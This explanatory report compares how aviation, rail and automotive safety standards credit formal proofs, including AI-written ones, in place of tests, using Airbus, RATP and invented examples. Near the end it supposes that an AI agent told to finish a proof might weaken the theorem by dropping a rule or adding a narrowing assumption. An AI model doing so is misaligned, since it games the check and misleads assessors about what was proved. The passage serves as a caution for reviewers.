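Brown and colleagues state that testing will always be mandatory for executable object code. Even a proof about machine instructions relies on a description of the processor, so a test is needed to run the program on the processor itself. For example, the limiter could correctly return 25 while the electronics that receive the number read it in half degrees. Also, proof can replace testing only for formally written requirements. Airbus kept its high-level requirements in ordinary language, so it verified them with integration tests, which also covered timing and hardware-related properties.

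Formal analysis can replace tests for some properties of the machine, including the longest a program can take to run and the most stack memory it can use. Airbus computes both from the compiled program with tools that predate AI-written proofs. The 2026 projects did not attempt timing proofs, so a supplier would still need such tools.

### What Airbus, Dassault and NASA did

Airbus's use of proof began with an experiment. In *Applying Formal Proof Techniques to Avionics Software*, Randimbivololona, Souyris and colleagues (1999) applied Caveat, a proof tool for C programs, to avionics code and concluded that it could significantly reduce the effort of verification by testing. From 2001, a group at Airbus moved such tools from research to the teams that write avionics software.

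The resulting technique, unit proof, replaced unit testing, in which engineers run each function separately to check it against its low-level requirements. During design, an engineer writes each function's requirements as a contract. A programmer then writes the function in C, and an engineer runs the proof tool on the function and its contract, checks the data flow, and examines whatever the tool fails to prove. *Formal Verification Workbench for Airbus Avionics Software* (Duprat, Favre-Felix and Souyris, 2006) reports that unit proof changed only the design and unit validation phases of the development process.

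Airbus first used unit proof for certification credit on the A380. *Lessons from 20 Years of Industrial Formal Methods* reports proofs about significant portions of the aircraft's Flight Control and Guidance Unit. DO-178B was still in force, so Airbus had to get unit proof approved as an alternative method, and Joyce recalls that persuading the authorities was apparently not trivial. Airbus later used unit proof for parts of the critical software on the A400M military transport and the A350 airliner. Unit proof replaced both normal-input and abnormal-input tests, except those for run-time errors.

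Moy and Ledinot, whose co-authors included an Airbus specialist, report that unit proof took less effort overall than unit testing, even counting the extra work of examining the compiler's output. They give no percentage, but attribute the reduction mainly to maintenance, because the tool reruns the proofs automatically when the code changes.

Since 2004, Dassault Aviation has experimented with proving that the flight-control software of its Falcon business jets behaves correctly when it receives abnormal inputs. The units it analysed averaged about 50,000 lines of C, generated automatically from graphical models. Each model contained a few hundred assertions, 90 per cent of them simple limits on the range of a value. Dassault proved about 85 per cent of the assertions by abstract interpretation and the rest by deductive verification. The analysis accounted for floating-point precision and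 checked for overflow. Dassault was proving range properties of real floating-point control laws more than a decade before the AI projects of 2026, which mostly avoided floating-point arithmetic.

An expert needed about a person-month to set up the analysis. The manual method it replaced also took about a person-month, but engineers had to repeat it for every release. Dassault saved no effort on the first release and roughly a person-month on each later one. The manual method was also an analysis, not a test campaign, so these figures don't measure how much testing a proof can save.

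In 2012, NASA's Langley research centre commissioned Boeing and Rockwell Collins to show how an applicant might use DO-333. The resulting report, *DO-333 Case Studies* (2014), describes three ways to verify a dual-channel flight guidance system: theorem proving, model checking and abstract interpretation. *DO-333 Case Studies* concentrates on the evidence that an applicant could submit for each verification objective. It does not cover a complete certification effort, and no authority had to decide whether to accept the evidence.

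### Why so few companies followed

If cost had been the only obstacle to proof, more companies should have followed Airbus and Dassault, which both judged it cost-effective with the tools of the 2000s. Aviation companies had a strong reason to look for savings, because verification could cost up to seven times as much as the other development activities, according to Moy and Ledinot.

Cost did discourage newcomers, because the expense came with the first release, before any savings. AI reduces this obstacle more directly than it reduces the others.

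A shortage of skills was a separate problem. At Dassault, setting up the analysis required deep knowledge of both the flight-control model and abstract interpretation, although the model verifiers could rerun it without an expert until the algorithm changed substantially. Airbus depended on better automation. *From 80% to 99%* (Correnson, 2017) presents a collaboration to automate more of the proof work in Frama-C, a tool for verifying C programs. AI agents can now provide much of the skill needed to find a proof, but a supplier still needs people who can defend the proof's assumptions to an authority.

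Applicants also lacked precedents. NASA commissioned its case studies expecting that companies would need more guidance than DO-333 contained. It later sponsored a second study, *Qualification of Formal Methods Tools under DO-330*, because formal methods tools had rarely gone through qualification, the process of showing that a tool is dependable enough for certification work. A programme manager with a fixed delivery date has good reason to prefer testing, which the authority has accepted many times before.

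Assessors had seen few proofs. Regulators had known about formal methods since at least 1993, when the computer scientist John Rushby wrote a thorough guidance document on them for the FAA, according to the trade magazine Military Embedded Systems. But Joyce's open questions in 2011 were practical, such as how an applicant should document a theorem-proving result and how many requirements one result should address. The user group was still clarifying the tables in DO-333 in 2020 and 2022.

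Cheaper proofs will at first do little to create precedents or make assessors familiar with proofs, and they could make matters worse. An assessor who has never reviewed a proof would find a few pages of function contracts much easier to start with than millions of lines about machine code. A supplier seeking the first credit for an AI-written proof would therefore be wise to choose something like Airbus's unit proof, with short contracts on individual functions. If more suppliers apply because proofs have become affordable, precedents will accumulate.

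### What credit a proof can earn

The following table groups the main objectives and lists the most credit a proof can receive for each, judging by the drafters' account and Airbus's practice. The authority decides how much credit to give in each case.

| Objective | Credit for a proof | What the applicant must still do |
|---|---|---|
| Each level of requirements, and the source code, complies with the level above | Full, if both levels are formal | Review the translation into formal notation |
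| Requirements are consistent with one another | Full, if they are formal | Review the translation into formal notation |
| Derived requirements are correct and have a valid reason | None | Review them |
| Requirements and code conform to the project's standards | Partial | Review the rules that a tool cannot check |
| Object code complies with low-level requirements | Full, as in unit proof | Show that compilation preserves the proved properties, or prove the object code directly |
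| Object code complies with high-level requirements | Partial | Run integration tests |
| Object code withstands abnormal inputs | Partial | Test the cases that the proofs do not cover |
| Object code is compatible with the target computer | Partial, for example execution time and stack use | Test on the real hardware |
| Verification covers every requirement | Full | Verify every assumption |
| Verification covers the code structure | Partial | Review the requirements for completeness and the code for unreachable parts |
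| Planning, configuration management and quality assurance | None | The same work as on any project |

The no-crash theorems from 2026 would fit mainly in the row on abnormal inputs. Most low-level requirements specify what result a function must compute, and the theorems would get no credit for that because they don't show that the result is right.

The conditions for this credit concern the notation, the soundness of the method, the assumptions and the results, not who or what wrote the proof. This follows from the committee's instructions to keep the standard's objectives independent of technology, which Pothon (2012) records in *DO-178C/ED-12C versus DO-178B/ED-12B*. An AI-written proof is therefore eligible on the same terms as one written by a specialist.

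Authorship matters indirectly because many level A objectives require independence. An engineer who took no part in the work can review an AI agent's translation of a requirement into formal notation. If a second copy of the same model reviews it instead, the applicant would have to persuade the authority that the two copies are independent, even though both could misread the requirement in the same way.

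## Finding what a railway assessor will accept a proof for

Railway suppliers have used proof for longer than aircraft makers and on many more systems. The best-known example is Paris Métro line 14, which opened in 1998 with safety software that its developers had proved. But the European rail standard gives less credit for a proof than DO-333 does, because it still requires component testing at the two highest integrity levels.

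### Which standard applies

In November 2023, EN 50716 replaced two standards, EN 50128 for signalling software and EN 50657 for software on board trains. CENELEC gave national standards bodies until 30 October 2026 to withdraw conflicting standards. Suppliers may still reuse software they developed under any version of the earlier standards. After a minor change to existing software, only the maintenance clause of EN 50716 applies, so the new standard does not require anyone to prove or retest a working system from scratch.

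### How the technique tables work

Each table covers one stage of development. A supplier must justify leaving out a highly recommended technique, but not one that is merely recommended.

Notes under several tables list approved combinations of techniques. If the supplier uses one of these combinations, the assessor must accept it and may check only that the team applied the techniques correctly. If the supplier justifies a different set, the assessor may accept it but does not have to. A proof is therefore most useful to a supplier where an approved combination includes it.

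| Technique | Basic Integrity | SIL 1 and 2 | SIL 3 and 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal methods, as a way of modelling | no recommendation | highly recommended | highly recommended |
| Formal proof of a component | no recommendation | recommended | highly recommended |
| Static analysis of a component | no recommendation | highly recommended | highly recommended |
| Testing of a component | highly recommended | highly recommended | mandatory |
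| Coverage of a component's code | no recommendation | highly recommended | highly recommended |
| Testing during integration | highly recommended | highly recommended | highly recommended |
| Testing of the complete software | highly recommended | highly recommended | mandatory |

At SIL 3 and 4, CENELEC approves two combinations of methods for checking a component. One is formal proof, testing and coverage, and the other replaces proof with static analysis, which means examining the code without running it, for example by tracing which variables each part reads and writes. A proof can therefore replace static analysis but not testing, and a supplier who does static analysis can omit the proof without giving a reason.

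At SIL 1 and 2, no approved combination includes proof. The supplier needs coverage together with either static analysis or testing. A supplier who wanted to use a proof instead would have to persuade the assessor to accept it.

Suppliers must test components, but they have some room to negotiate. Specific kinds of test, such as trying values at the edge of a permitted range, are at most highly recommended, so a supplier can justify a different selection. Tests of the integrated software can also count towards the coverage of its components. With a convincing proof, a supplier could argue for fewer component tests, but not for skipping them entirely.

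Test coverage rules are looser for railways than for aviation. From SIL 1 upward, CENELEC highly recommends that tests execute every statement. At SIL 3 and 4, a supplier who measures coverage component by component can choose branches plus compound conditions, branches plus data flow, or complete paths. Choosing branches plus data flow avoids MC/DC, which DO-178C requires at level A. The supplier must also use a suitable technique to show that any code it cannot practicably test is correct. A proof would suit a branch that runs only after a hardware fault that testers cannot easily reproduce.

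EN 50716 has no equivalent of the four conditions that replace structural coverage in DO-333. In *Validation and Verification of METEOR safety software*, Boulanger, an assessor at the certification body CERTIFER, lists this among the difficulties of using formal methods under EN 50128, because a developer who replaces tests with properties needs a way to guarantee that the properties cover the whole model. For models, CENELEC asks developers to define their own coverage criteria. An assessor who receives an AI-written proof could reasonably apply the aviation conditions, especially the ones that call for complete requirements and a search for code that serves none of them.

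CENELEC's entry on artificial intelligence and machine learning is not a reason to reject a proof written by an AI agent, though an assessor might read it that way. CENELEC does not recommend either technique at SIL 1 to 4, but the entry is in the table on software architecture. The accompanying guidance is about trained components that run in the delivered system, and an agent that writes a proof adds nothing to the software on the train.

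### What changed from EN 50128

Abu-Alqumsan and Erkkinen, in *Build Railway Applications to EN 50716 with Model-Based Design*, state that the new standard raised formal methods to highly recommended at every SIL. Both work for MathWorks, which sells modelling and verification software. Their claim is true of one table, which lists ways of modelling software and applies only to suppliers who use modelling. Those suppliers have to choose only one of the table's ten highly recommended techniques, and a diagram of the system's states would be enough.

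Boulanger reproduces several tables from the final draft of EN 50128:2011. In that draft, the tables for requirements, architecture and design listed formal methods in separate rows, recommending them at SIL 1 and 2 and highly recommending them at SIL 3 and 4. EN 50716 omits those rows and keeps formal methods only as a form of modelling. Eight of the ten modelling techniques now have a stronger recommendation at SIL 1 and 2, so formal methods gained no special status. Formal proof of a component is still only recommended at SIL 1 and 2. The coverage entries in EN 50716 match those that Verifysoft's *EN 50128* gives for the old standard.

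### How the B method turns a specification into code

Paris's transport operator, RATP, became interested in proof because of SACEM, a computer system that controls the spacing and speed of trains on the RER A line. Track tests revealed unsafe behaviour after validation had ended. *25 years of formal methods at RATP* (Bonvoisin, 2017) reports that software experts then attempted a formal proof without any tools, which allowed them to fix safety bugs that the test campaigns had missed. RATP had detected no unsafe behaviour in 26 years of operation.

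For line 14, RATP promoted the B method, in which engineers write a mathematical specification and turn it into code in small steps, proving each step. An invented example shows how this works. Suppose the software gives each train one section of track, and no two trains may hold the same section. If pos(t) is the section that train t holds, the specification contains this property:

∀ t, u: t ≠ u ⇒ pos(t) ≠ pos(u)

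The model also contains an operation, move(t, s), which gives section s to train t, provided no train holds s. A tool then generates proof obligations, the statements that must be true for the model to be correct. These include statements that the property holds when the software starts and that every operation preserves it (*The CLEARSY Safety Platform*, 2020). The move operation preserves the property that no two trains share a section, because it gives train t a section that no other train held and the other trains keep theirs.

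The next step, called refinement, brings the model closer to code. The engineer adds a table, occ, with a true-or-false entry for each section, and states that occ(s) is true exactly when some train holds s. The operation becomes:

```
if occ(s) = FALSE then
    occ(pos(t)) := FALSE;
    occ(s) := TRUE;
    pos(t) := s
end
```

A new proof obligation requires the table to match the trains' positions afterwards. If the engineer forgot the line that sets occ(s) to TRUE, the proof would fail because the table would show an occupied section as free. The software could then give that section to a second train. The line that frees the old section is correct only because no other train held it, which the original property guarantees.

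Engineers repeat this until the model uses only B0, a simple form of B without sets or quantifiers (Leuschel, 2024, *Programming in B*). A translator then produces code in a language such as Ada. In B, engineers develop the program and its proof together, whereas most of the AI projects of 2026 started from existing programs.

### What the proof replaced on line 14

Line 14's developers wrote over 110,000 lines of B, from which they generated 86,000 lines of Ada. These figures come from *Applying a Formal Method in Industry* (Lecomte, Deharbe and colleagues, 2020), a review by staff of ClearSy, which makes the B tool set Atelier B. The review also describes a typical train-protection program with about 100,000 lines of B and 23,000 proof obligations. The tool proved 83 per cent of these obligations automatically. Engineers had to guide it through the other 3,900 or so, which is the most time-consuming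 task in such a project.

Engineers on that program also added 3,000 mathematical rules to help the prover. Tools proved 85 per cent of them. For each of the others, an engineer writes a proof in ordinary language and a third party reviews it. These proofs matter to an assessor because a false rule could let the prover accept a false statement about the software.

AI could help with both the guided proofs and the rules. *BARReL* (2026) presents a tool that brings B proof obligations into Lean, whose kernel checks every proof. The tool's automation covers only side conditions, such as whether an expression has a meaning. People still have to write most proofs about preserved properties and refinement, and AI agents now write Lean proofs of this kind. The potential saving grows with the size of the program. *Interfacing Automatic Proof Agents in Atelier B* (2017) mentions a controller with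 160,000 proof obligations, and describes proof as a substantial part of the development cost even though most of it was already automatic.

Boulanger explains that on B projects, proof replaced the tests of individual components and of their integration with one another, but the complete software was still tested. In addition to the supplier's proof, RATP built 23 models of its own and ran 5,000 tests on a real-time simulator. *Validation And Verification Of METEOR Safety Software* (Boulanger and Gallardo, 2000) describes how RATP drew up its own tests for the final software.

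Accounts of what RATP's tests and reviews found differ. Lecomte and colleagues write that after the proof was complete, nobody detected a bug during validation, on the track or in service. Boulanger reports that RATP's validation produced 400 safety remarks on the software specifications and 110 anomalies in the safety software, and that the developers corrected all the safety-critical anomalies before the final release. Both accounts could be true if RATP found the anomalies before the proof was finished, or if they were in parts the proof did not cover, but neither source settles this. The 400 remarks are easier to explain because they concerned the specifications, which a proof takes as given.

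Boulanger and Lecomte et al. agree that the software has run without trouble since 1998. This record is encouraging, but it covers too few hours to demonstrate a very low failure rate. Even if all 19 original trains had run day and night until 2020, they would have accumulated less than four million hours. The record also doesn't separate the effect of the proof from that of RATP's 5,000 tests.

An assessor could not simply apply line 14's approach to a new SIL 4 project, because EN 50716 makes component testing mandatory. An informative annex to the standard acknowledges that models can reduce the need for some activities, particularly with formal proof, but it cannot override a mandatory entry. A supplier who wants to omit nearly all component tests should therefore settle this with the assessor before development begins.

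### Proving that the track data are right

Suppliers usually install the same signalling program on many lines and configure it with data about each one, such as signal positions and speed limits. Correct software can still cause a collision if these data are wrong. In the early 2000s people checked them by hand. Lecomte and colleagues report that checking 100,000 items against 1,000 rules usually took more than six months, during which the items kept changing.

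Since 2003 engineers have written such rules in the mathematical language of B. One rule requires every signal inside an interlocking's territory to appear in that interlocking's list of signals. The model checker ProB then searches the data and reports each signal that breaks the rule. Checking now takes minutes, not counting the time to write the rules. By 2020 engineers had developed more than 2,500 rules and applied them on several metro lines, and the French national railway planned 2,500 more for its main lines.

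This technique proves facts about one fixed set of data, which is much easier than proving how a program behaves for every input. Independent engineers still read each rule and test it with faulty data to make sure that it raises an alarm.

The standard highly recommends formal proof of data at SIL 3 and 4, but neither approved combination includes it. Functional testing of the configured system is mandatory at every level. Data validation spread because it saved months of work, though no rule required suppliers to use it.

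### Why rail adopted proof first

Much railway logic is discrete, such as the yes-or-no conditions of an interlocking. According to Lecomte and colleagues, train-protection software written in B uses integers instead of floating-point arithmetic, even to calculate how a train will brake on a slope.

A train also has a safe state, because in most emergencies it can stop. The safety property can then be "brake unless the way ahead is certainly clear", and the proof does not have to show that the train ever moves. Hardware can deal with some failures that the proof leaves out. CENELEC describes a design in which two versions of a program run on the same inputs and the system switches to a safe output if they disagree. Engineers can also make the brakes apply when a computer stops responding. A system without a safe state must keep producing good outputs, for instance by taking a majority vote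 among several versions.

Rail also had a customer, RATP, that asked for proof. After its experience with SACEM, RATP promoted the B method for line 14 in 1993. Siemens later adapted the line 14 product for many other metro lines, and Leuschel reports that about 100 lines use an Alstom train-control product whose developers generate code from B. Each company could spread the cost of a proved design over many sales.

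### How far the same conditions hold for aircraft and cars

Every sector uses discrete logic. The sequence that lowers an aircraft's landing gear and the logic that stops a car from shifting into reverse at speed both resemble a railway interlocking, so the railway's use of proof should carry over well to such functions. Flight-control laws and stability control in cars are less like the railway examples, although Dassault's work on its business jets showed that engineers can prove ranges for the values in floating-point code.

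The idea of a safe state carries over less well to aircraft and cars. A pilot can disconnect an autopilot, but the software that moves the control surfaces has to keep working until the aircraft lands. Some car functions can switch off safely, but sudden braking on a motorway can cause a crash. For functions that must keep running, the proof has to show that the right output arrives on time, and most of the 2026 projects did not attempt this.

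Lecomte and colleagues found that industry adopts formal methods only if standards require them, customers require them or they speed up a process about tenfold. Few customers require them, because airlines and car buyers choose finished products and rarely specify how a manufacturer verifies its software. In the earlier invented example, AI cut the cost of a proof project by a factor of three for the first release and seven over the life of the product. By the tenfold rule of thumb, cheaper proofs alone might not be enough.

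AI may do more to reduce resistance to new working methods. Companies in other industries told ClearSy that they did not want to change their development cycle or recruit people with doctorates. Even in rail, B was used for only a narrow range of software, partly because developers had to learn to work with abstract models. Data validation met less resistance because engineers could apply it to finished data without changing how they wrote software. Similarly, a supplier could commission AI-written proofs about code its engineers had developed in the usual way, but it would still need someone who could write and defend the specification.

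## Finding what automotive and general industrial standards accept a proof for

Car makers have more room than railway suppliers to replace a test with a proof. ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, does not make any test of a software unit mandatory. But it has no supplement like DO-333 that explains how to justify the replacement, so the maker must construct the argument and the assessor must judge it with little guidance.

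### How ISO 26262 grades proofs and tests

Part 6 of the standard covers software. The current edition (ISO, 2018) lists methods for each stage of development and grades them by ASIL.

| Method | ASIL A | ASIL B | ASIL C | ASIL D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal notation for the architecture or a unit's design | recommended | recommended | recommended | recommended |
| Formal verification of the architecture or a unit | no recommendation | no recommendation | recommended | recommended |
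| Semi-formal verification of a unit | recommended | recommended | highly recommended | highly recommended |
| Static code analysis of a unit | highly recommended | highly recommended | highly recommended | highly recommended |
| Abstract interpretation of a unit | recommended | recommended | recommended | recommended |
| Requirements-based test of a unit | highly recommended | highly recommended | highly recommended | highly recommended |
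| Statement coverage | highly recommended | highly recommended | recommended | recommended |
| Branch coverage | recommended | highly recommended | highly recommended | highly recommended |
| MC/DC | recommended | recommended | recommended | highly recommended |

ISO 26262 never highly recommends formal verification, even at ASIL D, and does not list it among the methods for verifying integrated software. At ASIL C and D, it recommends semi-formal verification more strongly, which uses notations such as pseudocode and Simulink diagrams. This may reflect cost, since few car makers could have afforded proofs when ISO wrote the recommendations.

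The grades matter less than they would in rail because the methods in the table above are alternatives. The maker chooses an appropriate combination, which may include methods that ISO does not list. It should prefer the highly recommended methods, and it must explain why the combination, or even a single method, meets the underlying requirement. It can therefore propose a proof in place of a highly recommended unit test at ASIL D and still comply with the standard.

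### Arguing for a proof instead of a test

Suppose a supplier uses the angle limiter in an ASIL D steering system and wants to replace its unit tests with a proof. The rationale for doing so has to address everything ISO expects unit verification to show, and a proof about the function's result covers only some of it.

| What unit verification must show | What the proof contributes | What else the supplier needs |
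|---|---|---|
| The code complies with its design | Full evidence, if the design is in formal notation | Review of the translation into that notation |
| The unit respects the hardware-software interface | Correct results for the inputs it assumes | Evidence that the hardware delivers those inputs in the expected units |
| The unit does nothing unintended | Evidence about the data flow, if the specification includes it | Inspection for unreachable code |
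| The unit has enough time and memory | Usually none | Timing and stack analysis |
| Safety measures work | Evidence that range checks reject bad inputs | Tests that simulate hardware faults |

ISO highly recommends control flow and data flow analysis at ASIL C and D and accepts that formal verification can include both. A supplier who specifies which data each function may read and write could therefore use one proof project to cover three entries in the table of methods.

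Structural coverage is harder to replace. ISO requires the supplier to measure it and considers a low target insufficient without a rationale. With no unit tests, the coverage is zero. The supplier may offer a rationale based on other methods, and ISO mentions inspection as a way to verify code that the tests did not reach. A proof could serve the same purpose, but ISO sets no conditions like the four in DO-333. An assessor could apply those four, as an assessor in rail could.

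A cautious supplier would keep a small set of requirements-based tests, which take little work for a function like this, and use the proof to argue that the extra tests needed for MC/DC are unnecessary. The assessor would then have to accept a much smaller departure from normal practice.

The label "formal verification" also covers techniques of different strength. ESBMC, a model checker first developed for embedded C programs, can search for failures up to a fixed number of steps. If a controller runs 100 times a second, a search of 500 cycles covers only its first five seconds. Dantas, Cordeiro and Junior (2026) explain in *ESBMC* that the tool can also use induction to prove a property for executions of any length. An assessor needs to know which method the supplier used. Dantas and colleagues, who include ESBMC's lead developer, list compliance with safety standards among the tool's open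 challenges.

AI can produce the code and the formal evidence together, but someone still has to write the rationale. Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built a system in which a language model writes a controller in Java, and other tools extract formal models from the code, check them, and return any failures to the language model for correction. They tried it on three controllers for robots, one of them an underwater vehicle. All 15 runs produced code that passed every check, whereas none of 30 single attempts without this feedback did. The developer never has to read the formal models, but under ISO 26262 a supplier who hadn't read them would struggle to explain why they represent the code faithfully. Wei and colleagues call the result a step toward certification.

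### Separating software of different levels

Car makers may benefit more from proofs that programs are isolated from one another than from proofs that replace unit tests. HORIBA MIRA's *Evolution of Functional Safety* (2025), a presentation by an engineering consultancy, describes a shift from separate controllers for functions such as braking and steering to central computers that run many functions. If software of different levels shares a computer, ISO requires the maker to develop all of it to the highest level present, unless the maker shows that the parts will not interfere with each other. On a computer with one ASIL D function, a convincing proof of isolation could spare the maker from applying ASIL D methods to everything else.

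People and AI agents have already verified some operating-system kernels, which enforce this isolation. But ISO's definition of interference includes one program delaying another's access to a shared resource, and the AI-written proofs from 2026 mostly leave timing out. At ASIL D the maker also needs hardware support, such as a memory protection unit, and must produce evidence during integration that the separation works.

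### What the third edition may change

ISO confirmed the 2018 edition of part 6 in 2024 and has marked it for revision. A third edition is in draft. On 14 October 2026, ISO opened a 12-week ballot on the draft of part 8, which includes the rules on confidence in software tools. *Automotive Standards Update* (2026), from the consultancy Omnex, reports that part 6 had drawn about 300 comments, more than any other part. Omnex expects publication in the second quarter of 2028, but the ballot stage began a year earlier than Omnex had expected, so the new edition could appear sooner.

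The changes consultants have described concern AI inside the car. In *What to expect with version 3 of ISO 26262* (2024), UL Solutions expected ISO to adapt part 6 to machine learning. Omnex's list of gaps for the committees to address includes validating machine learning and handing control over to a driver, but not formal methods or AI tools that write proofs.

ISO/PAS 8800, a 2024 specification on AI in road vehicles, gives no specific guidelines for software tools that use AI, according to the scope published by Standards Australia. ELISA (2026), a project on using Linux in safety-critical systems, reports that the draft ISO 22440 has an appendix on classifying and qualifying AI tools. For now, a car supplier with an AI-written proof has to rely on the 2018 edition of ISO 26262, including its general rules on how much confidence a tool needs.

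### What the law requires

Ansys, a vendor of engineering software, describes ISO 26262 as "not a formal regulation" in *What Is ISO 26262?*. Manufacturers follow it because their customers expect it and because ignoring it could count against them in a product liability case. However, governments can make safety standards compulsory. China issued a mandatory national standard for autonomous driving systems in August 2026, according to China Daily's *Safety standard unveiled for autonomous driving systems* (2026).

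In the US, manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal standards that mostly specify how a vehicle must perform. The standard for electronic stability control, for example, requires a car to complete a steering manoeuvre on a test track without spinning out. The manufacturer does not have to submit a proof about the software, or any other ISO 26262 evidence, before selling the car. A proof could still help if the regulator later investigates a suspected defect.

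The United Nations regulations require the maker to show some of its safety evidence before sale. In the regulation on steering equipment, an annex on electronic control systems requires the maker to document how the system works and how it stays safe when something fails. A technical service, an organisation that the approval authority designates, examines the documents and tests the system. The regulation on automated lane keeping also requires assessors to be competent in ISO 26262. A maker could include a proof in its documents, but neither regulation requires one.

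Under ISO 26262, a functional safety assessor examines the evidence at ASIL C and D and recommends acceptance, conditional acceptance or rejection. At ASIL D the assessor must be independent of the department that developed the product, but may work for the same company. Companies can also hire an outside body. In a presentation, O'Brien (2025) describes the role of one such body, exida, as impartial third-party technical review. These assessors judge whether the argument for a proof is good enough, but unlike an aviation authority, they have no legal power to keep the product off the market.

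### A documented use in cars

The best-known use of formal verification on a production car's software came in 2010 and 2011, when a NASA team investigated for the US regulator whether the electronic throttle control in Toyota cars could explain reports of unintended acceleration. The team applied the SPIN model checker to selected parts of a 2005 Camry's software, which had about 280,000 lines of code, and also used static analysis, simulation and hardware tests. They found no electronic fault that could open the throttle far enough to explain the dangerous incidents, but they cautioned that this did not prove such a fault was impossible.

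Because SPIN explored only models of selected parts, it could not rule out faults in the rest of the software or in the hardware. The investigation also took place after the cars were on the road and before ISO published the first edition of ISO 26262 later in 2011, so it is not a precedent for certification credit.

Published accounts of car makers using proofs as ISO 26262 evidence are much scarcer than accounts of Airbus's unit proof or the B method in rail. This may be partly because the evidence usually goes to a customer or a hired assessor, who has little reason to publish it. A supplier preparing an AI-written proof would therefore find few automotive examples to follow.

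### The chain of evidence in IEC 61508

ISO adapted ISO 26262 from IEC 61508, the general standard for industrial equipment such as chemical plant controllers. Part 3, which covers software, also grades techniques by safety integrity level (SIL). It recommends formal proof for verifying software at SIL 2 and 3 and highly recommends it at SIL 4.

In August 2024, IEC (2024) added a technical specification, IEC TS 61508-3-2, for suppliers who use mathematical and logical techniques to establish exact properties of software. IEC added it because software developed with the techniques in part 3 of IEC 61508 can still fail while running, and newer techniques can rule out many of these failures. The specification covers the chain from formal safety requirements through design and source code to object code. Suppliers can use some or all of the checks along this chain, called assurance points, to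 increase confidence that the software meets its SIL.

An invented example shows what each link has to establish. A controller must close a feed valve whenever the pressure *p* in a tank reaches 10 bar. The formal safety requirement is:

*p* ≥ 10 ⇒ the valve is closed

The design has to take account of the sensor, which may be wrong by up to 0.1 bar. A converter turns its signal into a whole number from 0 to 4095, with 256 steps per bar, and rounds down. A true pressure of 10 bar may therefore appear as 9.9 bar, which the converter reports as 2534. The design requirement is:

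*raw* ≥ 2534 ⇒ the valve is closed

The supplier proves that this design requirement implies the safety requirement, provided the sensor stays within its tolerance. A programmer then writes code that converts the reading to tenths of a bar:

```c
tenths = raw * 10 / 256;
close_valve = (tenths >= 98);
```

A reading of 2534 gives 98 after rounding down, so the valve closes. With mathematical integers, the valve also closes at every higher reading, and the proof succeeds. But if the processor uses 16-bit integers, which cannot exceed 32,767, the multiplication overflows at readings of 3277 (about 12.8 bar) and above. On most processors the result becomes negative, and the controller opens the valve at the most dangerous pressures. A proof that uses the processor's actual arithmetic fails and exposes the fault. IEC devotes a separate clause to run-time errors and exceptions such as this one.

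The last link is compilation. As in aviation, the supplier can either show that the proved properties survive compilation or prove them directly for the object code. A proof that the compiled code never crashes would not supply the earlier links, since a controller can run without crashing and never close the valve.

IEC also defines some terms more strictly than ISO. Its definition of abstract interpretation covers only sound analyses, whereas ISO's broader description could include tools that miss errors. A car supplier who claims credit for abstract interpretation should therefore state whether the tool is sound. The supplier could also organise the rationale for a proof around IEC's chain, since ISO accepts methods from outside its tables.

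### Comparing aviation, rail and cars

| | Aviation: DO-178C and DO-333 | Rail: EN 50716 | Cars: ISO 26262 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic approach | Objectives to meet | Tables of techniques, some mandatory | Recommended methods, with room for argument |
| Proof instead of unit tests at the highest level | Possible under DO-333's conditions | No, because component testing is mandatory | Possible if the assessor accepts the rationale |
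| Proof instead of structural coverage | Possible under four conditions | Open to argument, especially for code that is impractical to test | Possible with a rationale, but without set conditions |
| Testing of the complete software | Still needed | Mandatory | Still needed |
| Who judges the evidence | Certification authority | Assessor, and a safety authority where the system needs authorisation | Assessor, and an approval authority where type approval applies |

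The same proof of the angle limiter could therefore replace the unit tests in an aircraft or a car, but not in a SIL 4 railway system. The car supplier would be the least certain, because without set conditions two assessors might reasonably give different answers.

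## Judging whether the specification says enough

In every sector, the credit for a proof depends on which property the supplier proved. A program can have a proven property and still be useless or dangerous, even if it is as small as the angle limiter.

### Four specifications for the angle limiter

The specification used so far is a range rule:

∀ cmd: −25 ≤ limit_angle(cmd) ≤ 25

A function that always returns 0 satisfies it, although the control surface would then never respond to the pilot.

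An engineer can exclude that function with a tracking rule, which requires the limiter to pass on any command already within the limits:

∀ cmd: −25 ≤ cmd ≤ 25 ⇒ limit_angle(cmd) = cmd

The function that always returns 0 now fails, for example at a command of 10. But the following function satisfies both rules:

```c
int limit_angle(int cmd) {
    if (cmd > 25)  return -25;
    if (cmd < -25) return 25;
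    return cmd;
}
```

If the pilot asks for 40 degrees in one direction, the surface moves 25 degrees in the other. The result is within range, and the tracking rule does not apply to a command of 40. DO-333's completeness condition would expose this gap, because the two rules together do not determine the result for commands outside the limits.

Suppose the surface must also move gradually, by at most 2 degrees per cycle. The function then needs another input, prev, which is the angle it returned in the previous cycle. The rate rule is:

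∀ cmd, prev: |limit_angle(cmd, prev) − prev| ≤ 2

The rate rule conflicts with the tracking rule. If prev is 0 and the command is 20, the tracking rule requires a result of 20, but the rate rule allows at most 2. No program can satisfy both rules, so no agent can prove that a program does.

An agent told to finish the proof could weaken the theorem in two easy ways. It could drop the tracking rule, but then a function that always returns prev would pass, and the surface would never move. Or it could assume that the command never differs from prev by more than 2 degrees. The original limiter would then pass unchanged, but the theorem would no longer cover abrupt commands, which are the reason for having a rate limit.

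A better repair is to define the result exactly. The function limits the command to get a target, then moves towards the target by at most 2 degrees:

target = min(25, max(−25, cmd))

result = min(prev + 2, max(prev − 2, target))

If the surface starts at 0 and the command stays at 20, the angle is 2 after the first cycle, 4 after the second, and 20 after the tenth. A surface that starts within the limits stays within them, because each new angle lies between the previous angle and the target.

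The sensor that reads the pilot's control can also fail. Suppose it sets a flag, valid, to false when it detects a fault. The formulas above don't include the flag, so a program could satisfy them and still use readings from a faulty sensor. The engineer can add a rule that sets the target to 0 whenever valid is false, so that every combination of inputs has exactly one correct result.

The specification is complete, but it may still be wrong. Returning the surface to neutral could be sensible in level flight but harmful in a turn near the ground, where holding the last angle might be better. A flight-control engineer has to make that choice, and a proof cannot show whether it was right.

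### Theorems that cover no inputs

Most specifications include preconditions, which are assumptions about the inputs. If two preconditions contradict each other, no input satisfies them and the theorem covers nothing. Suppose one engineer records that commands run from −90 to 90 degrees. A colleague who counts in tenths of a degree records that a working sensor never delivers a value below 100. An agent that combines the two assumptions can prove this:

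∀ cmd: (−90 ≤ cmd ≤ 90 ∧ cmd ≥ 100) ⇒ limit_angle(cmd) = 7

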